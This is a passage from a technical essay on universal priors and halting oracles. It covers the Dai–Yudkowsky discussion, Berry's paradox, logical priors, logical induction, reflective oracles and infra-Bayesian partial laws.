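Yudkowsky then suggested a substitute that the logic could describe, a device that labels a sentence true if it holds within every set. Dai objected that the two devices might give different answers for the sentence "the axioms of set theory are not all true". This sentence is false of the universe of all sets. But if no single set is large enough to satisfy all the axioms, the sentence holds within every set, and the substitute would label it true. Yudkowsky doubted that this condition holds, and both men said that the subject was beyond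 their expertise. Dai's conclusion doesn't depend on this example, because by Tarski's theorem any substitute that the logic can describe will be wrong about some sentence.

### Berry's paradox

Dai's other argument is based on Berry's paradox, which concerns the phrase "the smallest whole number not definable in under eleven words". The phrase has ten words, so it seems to define a number that can't be defined that briefly.

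In his version, Dai takes any probability distribution P and considers the first object x for which

P(x) < 1/3^^^3.

The carets are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is a tower of three 3s, each the exponent of the one below, which comes to 3^27 or 7,625,597,484,987. 3^^^3 is a tower of that many 3s. Dai argues that a universal prior should give x a reasonable probability because x has a short definition. P gives x almost none, so by this argument P isn't universal.

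Some participants in the later discussion thought this proved the opposite. They argued that we chose x because P gives it a low probability, so perhaps x *ought* to have a low probability. Dai asked in reply how we can be sure that no uncomputable physics would let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us.

With a less extreme threshold, his reply makes sense for M. Let x be the first string, in order of length, to which M gives a probability of at most 2^(−1000). There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, and their probabilities add up to at most 1, so x has at most 1,000 bits. For any finite set of strings, we can write a program that halts exactly when M gives every string in the set a probability above 2^(−1000). By asking whether such programs halt, the owner of a halting oracle could halve the range of candidates each time and find x in 1,001 questions. Dai allows the aliens'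 box one question an hour, so this would take about six weeks. If we thought there was even a 2^(−100) chance that someone would do this and show us the result, M's probability for x would be far too low.

A short definition alone isn't a reason to expect to see x, so the argument about x depends on whether some device could find it. A halting oracle is enough for M, but M₁ or Dai's set-theoretic measure would require a more powerful device.

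Another objection is that the definition of x mentions P, so a full description of x must include a description of P, which may be long. This is correct but makes little difference, because even a trillion-page definition of P would be negligibly short compared with the number of bits needed to bring a prior down to 1/3^^^3.

### A prior that P does not dominate

Abram Demski questioned whether a prior should depend only on description length. He asked whether the paradox still arises if we assume only that a universal prior dominates the others. Dai answered with a new construction.

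For each n = 1, 2, 3, …, let xₙ be the first object with P(xₙ) < 1/3^^^n. We define a new distribution P′ by setting P′(xₙ) = 1/3^n. If the same object comes first for several values of n, we use the smallest such n. For every other object, P′(x) = c · P(x), where c makes the total equal to 1. This leaves enough probability for the other objects, because the xₙ receive at most 1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + … = 1/2. The next table shows the case where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are different.

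| n | 3^^^n | P(xₙ) | P′(xₙ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | less than 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 7,625,597,484,987 | less than 1 in 7.6 trillion | 1/9 |
| 3 | a tower of 7.6 trillion 3s | less than 1/3^^^3 | 1/27 |

If P dominated P′, there would be a fixed w > 0 such that P(x) ≥ w · P′(x) for every x. The second row requires w to be less than about 1 in 850 billion, and the third requires it to be less than 27/3^^^3. The upper bound on w approaches zero as n grows, so no positive w works. This is Hutter's block construction with definable priors in place of computable ones.

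The new argument doesn't assume anything about description length. It also doesn't require x to be something anyone might observe, which is both a strength and a weakness. It proves that P fails to dominate P′ but gives no reason to think P′ would make good predictions.

Demski also suspected that "the first object such that P(x) < 1/3^^^3" was ill-defined, because it seemed to refer to every level of the Tarski hierarchy. Dai replied that the phrase is well-defined for any particular well-defined P, and belongs at most one level above P. The difficulty arises only if we talk about all well-defined priors at once. Demski agreed, but as Dai pointed out, there is still an easy way to defeat any particular candidate for a universal prior.

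### Is induction impossible to formalise?

Any language has only countably many finite definitions, so it can define only countably many priors, and some mixture dominates all of them. But if a reasonably expressive language could define that mixture, it could also define the corresponding P′, which the mixture does not dominate. So no such language can define a prior that dominates every prior it can define. A richer language may define the mixture, but the same limit applies to it.

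This would show that nobody can formalise induction only if we assume that a formal theory of induction must dominate every definable prior. Solomonoff's theory doesn't meet that standard, and Yudkowsky's defence of it doesn't require it to. M only has to match the predictions that a program could calculate. Demski thought a good theory might be open to Dai's paradox and still explain why this was acceptable.

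Dai looked for a similar stopping place in logic. He suggested a language containing every truth that a computable mind could prove, since there would be no point in extending it for minds like ours. Demski replied that for any truth we can state, some program prints it as an axiom. The proposed language would therefore contain every truth that has a finite statement, including those nobody can recognise as true. The phrase "what a computable reasoner could predict" has the same ambiguity. M's guarantee is strong because it covers every program, including those nobody would have a reason to choose, but it doesn't tell a person which program to use.

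Dai's intuition may come from our ability to keep moving to more expressive languages. Whatever language someone uses to define a prior, we can describe a device that reports which sentences of that language are true, and give the device a small probability. But a person who revises a prior this way is following some procedure. If a program could carry out that procedure and produce a probability for each new symbol, M's log-loss bound would cover the person's predictions, however many languages they went through.

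Dai later stated his demand more precisely in the comments on *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*. He wanted a method that, for any formal language, gives positive probability to a device that can decide which sentences in that language are true. Failing that, he wanted a principled explanation of why some of these devices should get zero. Yudkowsky answered that "any formal language" must refer to some collection of languages, and that no language in the collection can define truth for all of them. For a countable collection, a mixture can give each of Dai's devices positive probability, but it may still give zero to a device that decides truth for all the languages at once.

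## Which other priors give oracle hypotheses positive probability?

Oracle machines and set theory extend the universal prior M by allowing more powerful sources of data. Three other designs change what counts as a hypothesis, making it a sentence in a formal language, a machine that consults an oracle about machines like itself, or a set of probability distributions.

### A sentence as a hypothesis

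Take the language of Peano arithmetic and add a symbol B, where B(i) means that the i-th bit of the data is 1. The oracle hypothesis H is then one sentence:

For every i, B(i) if and only if program i halts.

M assigns no probability to H, because M is defined only on observations. A prior over sentences gives every sentence a probability, and these probabilities must be consistent with logic. For instance, a sentence can't be more probable than one it implies. We update such a prior by conditioning. If the box's first answer is "halts", the new probability of H is P(H and B(1)) divided by P(B(1)).

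Abram Demski told Dai in 2009 that he was looking for a prior that could explicitly recognise a halting oracle, given enough evidence. He thought the drawback would be that this prior could not strictly dominate M, because any usable prior must have computable approximations.

Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir studied priors over sentences in 1982. In their setting, all possible worlds contain the ordinary whole numbers and differ only in the data, so every true sentence of arithmetic, including every fact about halting, has probability 1. Only one data stream makes H true, so if H has a prior of 2^(−50), the halting sequence has at least that probability. Gaifman and Snir proved that, as data accumulate, the probability of each sentence tends to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of data streams with prior probability zero. The halting sequence has positive probability, so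 it is not an exception, and a reasoner with this prior would approach certainty that the aliens' box is an oracle, if it is one.

No program can approximate such a prior, even in the limit. If a program's estimates converged to the right probabilities, the formula "the estimates for sentence n eventually stay above 1/2" would define the true sentences of arithmetic, which Tarski's theorem rules out. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) set aside a 2013 proposal by Hutter and others because it has no computable approximation.

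Demski's *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) gives up certainty about arithmetic. We start from the axioms and draw sentences at random, with shorter ones more likely. We keep a sentence only if it is consistent with everything kept so far. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it follows from what we keep. H only defines B, so it can't contradict the axioms, and we keep it whenever we draw it first. If we draw H first with probability 2^(−50), H has at least that probability. A program can approximate this prior by treating sentences as consistent until it finds a contradiction.

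A later version draws programs that list sentences, so one hypothesis can have infinitely many axioms. *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior*, a forum post, proves that this version dominates M. One of the programs runs M's universal machine on random input and lists sentences stating that the data are the bits the machine prints. Another lists sentences stating that the data list which sentences of arithmetic are true, so the data must encode a completion of Peano arithmetic. M gives the set of completions probability zero.

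The difference also appears in finite data. Suppose the new prior gives the completions a total of 2^(−50). M's total for the n-bit strings that begin some completion goes to zero as n grows, so it falls below 2^(−60) at some length. At least one string of that length is then over a thousand times more probable under the new prior than under M. According to the post, this result is still not very close to an agent meeting a halting oracle.

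### Programs that the axioms leave open

That gap exists partly because the axioms don't settle every question about halting. If a program halts, the axioms prove it, because a record of the run is a proof. But for some programs that never halt, the axioms can't prove that they don't. Otherwise we could solve the halting problem by searching for proofs. One example is a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, the program never halts, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the axioms can't prove this.

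Some consistent labellings of all the sentences of arithmetic therefore make "this program halts" true. They also make "the program is still running after t steps" true for every ordinary number t, so they never contradict anything we could observe.

This makes H weaker than it looks. If the box outputs "never halts" for a program that halts, the axioms eventually refute H. But they never refute H if the box wrongly outputs "halts" for the program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms. A prior that leaves these questions open still gives H positive probability after such a mistake.

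M gives probability zero even to data that fit this weaker H. For each e, consider the program that runs program e on input e and halts exactly when the output is 0. Let f(e) be 1 if the box classifies this new program as halting, and 0 if not. If program e outputs 0, f(e) is 1. If it outputs anything else, the axioms prove that the new program runs forever, so H requires f(e) to be 0. Either way, f(e) differs from program e's output. As described earlier, M gives probability zero to the set of 0-or-1 functions with this property, so it gives probability zero to every set of data that fits H.

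### A market in sentences

Demski's prior is consistent in the limit, but its approximations can be unreasonable for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical induction to give sensible probabilities along the way. They treat probabilities as prices in a simulated market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 0.7. Each day, a separate process adds some newly proved theorems to a list.

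Each trader is a program whose computing time on day n is bounded by a polynomial in n. On any day, we can value a trader's holdings in each world that the published theorems don't yet rule out. A trader *exploits* the market if these values, across all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable market that no such trader exploits.

The algorithm sets the prices for day n as follows:

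1. It takes the first n traders on a list of all of them and gives each one separate accounts with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It scales down any order that could lose more than the account's budget.
2. It combines the orders into those of a single large trader, with weight 2^(−k−b) for the k-th trader's account with a budget of $b. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the large trader could too.
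3. It searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The large trader's gains over all the days total at most $1, so neither it nor any other trader exploits the market.

Suitable prices always exist because the rules require a trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. If the large trader buys a share at 50 cents and sells it at 70, it does neither at some price in between. If it buys at every price, the algorithm sets the price at $1, where the trader can't profit from buying. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this argument to many sentences at once.

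Garrabrant and colleagues prove that each price approaches a limit. The limiting prices, written P∞, form a consistent probability distribution that gives every theorem probability 1. They also prove that P∞(φ) is above zero for every sentence φ that the axioms don't refute. If the price of φ went to zero, a trader with $1 could buy a share when the price fell below 1/2, another when it fell below 1/4, and so on. After 20 purchases, the trader would own 20 shares and have spent less than $1. Since the axioms never refute φ, every share would always pay $1 in some possible world, so the trader's possible gains would have no limit.

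This theorem covers H, so P∞(H) is above zero. The price on a particular day may still be zero. If all of a logical inductor's prices are set to zero on day 23, it is still a logical inductor, because the definition only concerns the long run. A further theorem says that P∞(φ) is at least a positive constant times 2^(−k), where k is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints φ, so simpler sentences have a higher lower bound.

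The limit also strictly dominates M. Garrabrant and colleagues add a symbol for each bit of the data and let P∞(x) be the limiting price of the sentence that says the data begin with x. Then P∞(x) is at least a fixed positive constant times M(x) for every string x, but no positive constant c makes M(x) at least c times P∞(x) for every x. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, attributes this to the completions of Peano arithmetic, as the forum post does. Demski's expectation in 2009 was therefore wrong. P∞ is limit-computable, but it can strictly dominate M because no program approximates it from below.

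This guarantee holds only in the limit. If we predict the n-th bit from the prices on day n, the method is computable, so by Putnam's theorem there is a computable sequence that it never learns to predict. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical and that their bounds on how fast it converges are poor.

### What the market makes of the box

If proofs later confirm the box's answers, the odds of H against guessing rise, as in the earlier example with 60 questions, but the evidence still doesn't distinguish an oracle from a fast computer that can find the same proofs.

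The market can never assign certainty to the claim that the program looking for a contradiction runs forever. But for any computable function f, it eventually assigns a probability near zero to the claim that the program halts within f(n) steps.

P∞ gives the oracle hypothesis H positive probability but gives the exact halting sequence probability zero. To see why, suppose the halting sequence had positive probability. Then it would account for at least 90% of the probability of one of its beginnings, s.

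We could now write a program, whose number i is larger than the length of s, that monitors the market. It halts as soon as the price of "the data begin with s, and B(i)" falls below a quarter of the price of "the data begin with s". If this program ran forever, the correct i-th bit would be 0, so the first price would have to fall to a tenth of the second or less, which would make the program halt. So the program does halt, the correct bit is 1, and the first price must later rise to at least 90% of the second. A trader can buy the first sentence when the program halts and sell it after the rise. With an endless series of such programs, each starting after the previous sale, the trader exploits the market, which contradicts the definition of a logical inductor.

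So the probability of "H is true and the first n answers are all correct" goes to zero as n grows. H may still gain on rival explanations that lose probability faster. But the usual theorems about Bayesian learning can fail on outcomes with probability zero, and the full sequence of correct answers is such an outcome. So these theorems don't guarantee that belief in H will approach 1, whereas under Gaifman and Snir's prior it does.

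### Predictors that can model each other

Reflective oracles address a different problem, which is that a Solomonoff predictor can't, in general, model another predictor of the same kind. Suppose the data come from a world where someone uses M and their predictions affect what happens next. M's predictions are uncomputable, so such a world may not match any hypothesis in M's mixture.

A halting oracle only moves the problem up a level. Kusum (2026) notes in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that the same is true of every oracle with definite answers.

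A reflective oracle avoids this by answering some questions at random. We give the oracle the data so far, a fraction p and a machine that uses coin flips, and ask whether the machine's next output will be 1 with probability greater than p. The machine may consult the same oracle. If the machine always produces an output, the oracle must answer yes when the probability is above p and no when it is below p. When the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

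Suppose a machine queries a reflective oracle on whether its own probability of printing 1 is above 0.8, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes would be wrong because the machine would always print 0, and a definite no would be wrong because it would always print 1. But the oracle's rules allow a random answer when the probability is exactly 0.8, and it is exactly 0.8 if the oracle answers yes with probability 0.2. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for games in which each player has to predict others who are predicting them. The priors it constructs are limit-computable.

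Some machines may never produce an output. If a machine prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat its probability of a 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5. This divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, so every machine defines a full probability measure. These measures are Kusum's hypotheses.

One of the hypotheses, which Kusum calls ξ, dominates all the others, and a machine with the oracle can compute ξ's predictions to any precision. Kusum also proves that any measure a program can compute from these predictions is itself one of the hypotheses. The hypotheses can therefore include a world that contains the predictor.

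The adversary that always supplies the bit with lower probability under M can be adapted to ξ. The adapted adversary uses the reflective oracle to compare ξ's probability for a 1 with 1/2, then supplies the less likely bit. It is now one of ξ's own hypotheses, so ξ's total squared error against it has a finite expected value. Whenever ξ's probability differs from 1/2, the adversary's bit is certain and ξ's prediction is off by more than 1/2, so with probability 1 this happens only finitely many times. After that, ξ predicts exactly 1/2, and the adversary's bits depend on the oracle's random answers.

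### Does a reflective oracle include a halting oracle?

A reflective oracle is not a halting oracle. Suppose a machine repeatedly queries the oracle about whether the machine itself prints 1 with probability above 1/2, and prints 1 as soon as the answer is no. If there were any chance of a no, the machine would eventually print 1, so the correct answer would be a definite yes. The oracle must therefore always answer yes, and the machine runs forever without printing anything. The rules permit this because they allow either answer when a machine never produces an output.

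For the same reason, the rules don't require correct answers about ordinary programs that run forever. If we added that requirement, some reflective oracle would still meet it. The hypotheses would then include the halting sequence, but the oracle would not be limit-computable.

A limit-computable reflective oracle O cannot let machines compute the halting sequence. If it did, machines with O could simulate any program that uses a halting oracle, so we could query O on whether such a program e prints 1 when run on its own text. Because O is limit-computable, a program d with a halting oracle could calculate the probability that O answers yes. Given e's text, d could then print 0 if that probability is above one half and 1 otherwise, with a small margin for error. Its output would differ from e's for every e that prints 0 or 1 on its own text. But d is itself such a program, so its output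 on its own text would have to differ from itself, which is impossible.

The version that a program can approximate therefore excludes a true halting oracle, and ξ, like M, gives the halting sequence probability zero. ξ still predicts the box's answers at least about as well as M, because one of its hypotheses, ν, gives every string at least as much probability as M does. Given data x, the machine for ν prints 1 with probability M(x1)/ν(x) and 0 with probability M(x0)/ν(x), and otherwise runs forever. The oracle divides the remaining probability between the two bits, so ν(x1) and ν(x0) can't fall below M(x1) and M(x0). ξ's total loss on the first million halting answers is thus at most 29 bits plus a constant.

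Kusum also proves that ξ is calibrated on every sequence, computable or not. For example, if ξ's probability for a "halts" answer is between 0.6 and 0.7 infinitely often, the share of "halts" among those answers approaches that range, though the proof gives less weight to predictions near the ends of the range. So even if ξ can't represent the box as an oracle, it can't stay systematically overconfident or underconfident about the answers.

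### Laws that cover only part of the data

Every hypothesis so far gives a probability to all of the data. We could instead state a law for one part and leave the rest open:

Odd-numbered bits can be anything.
Each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it.

The odd-numbered bits might come from a halting oracle, but the law that each even-numbered bit copies the one before it is simple and computable. We can represent this law as the set of all probability distributions under which it holds. Vanessa Kosoy developed a way to predict with such sets in a 2017 paper on incomplete models. She and Alexander Appel later extended the idea to agents that make decisions, under the name infra-Bayesianism.

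M learns this partial law when the odd bits are the digits of Omega, but it doesn't always learn partial laws. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane used M's predictions to help choose the odd bits of a sequence on which M infinitely often gives the correct even bit a probability well below 1. Kusum notes that the rescaled version of M does learn every computable law of this kind that specifies exact bits.

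M's log-loss bound doesn't prevent the failure, because a partial law isn't a complete hypothesis that M can dominate. Kusum avoids this problem with the reflective predictor ξ. A second predictor can use ξ's probabilities for the odd bits and follow the law for the even bits. By the closure result, this second predictor is one of ξ's hypotheses, so ξ's total log loss can exceed the second predictor's by only a limited number of bits. If the limit is 100 bits, ξ can give the correct even bit a probability of 0.7 or less at most 194 times, since each of these predictions adds at least 0.51 bits to its loss.

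The argument also works for laws that set computable upper and lower bounds on the probability of the next bit. Kusum proves that, for any true source that obeys the law, the squared distances between ξ's predictions and the permitted range have a finite expected sum. This sum is at most about 0.35 times the length of the law's description in bits, plus a constant.

A partial law can describe how a halting oracle's answers are related. Suppose the scientists ask about two programs, and then about a third that runs both and halts if either does. The third answer should be "halts" exactly when at least one of the first two was. A program can check this rule from the questions and answers alone, and ξ will learn it if it always holds. But a box that always answered "never halts" would obey the rule too.

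The full oracle hypothesis doesn't fit this framework as easily. A law expressing it would have to specify every bit of the halting sequence, so its bounds would be uncomputable and Kusum's theorem wouldn't cover it. We could still add it to the list of laws, since a set may contain a single uncomputable distribution, but that would be the same step as adding the halting sequence to M.

Infra-Bayesian agents also treat the open part differently from Bayesian ones, by choosing the action with the best expected payoff in the worst case the law allows. Suppose an agent accepts only the law about the third answer. It would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the third answer fits the first two. It would pay nothing for a ticket on the first answer, however often the box had been right, because the law allows that answer to be anything. Updating is also more complicated. If we only conditioned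 every distribution in the set, we would lose the information about how well each had predicted the data. An infra-Bayesian update therefore keeps a weight for each distribution, along with the expected payoff under that distribution from events that didn't happen.

### How the designs compare

| Design | Does it include the oracle hypothesis? | Can a program approximate it in the limit? | What does it guarantee? |
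|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences, with arithmetic fixed | Yes, and the halting sequence has positive probability | No | Belief in H approaches 1 if the box is an oracle |
| Logical induction | Yes, as a sentence, but the halting sequence has probability zero | Yes | The limit loses at most a constant more than M |
| Limit-computable reflective oracle | No | Yes | ξ loses at most a constant more than M, and can model worlds that contain it |
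| Partial laws with computable bounds | No, only some regularities in the answers | Yes, with ξ as the predictor | Predictions approach the law's bounds, but the law promises nothing about the rest |

We don't need any of these designs just to give the halting sequence positive probability, since we can add it to M directly and keep the predictions limit-computable. But the resulting prior still assigns no probability to H as a statement, and its hypotheses can still leave out worlds that depend on its own predictions. If we used its computable approximations as market prices, the trader who buys when a program halts and sells after the price rises could exploit them.
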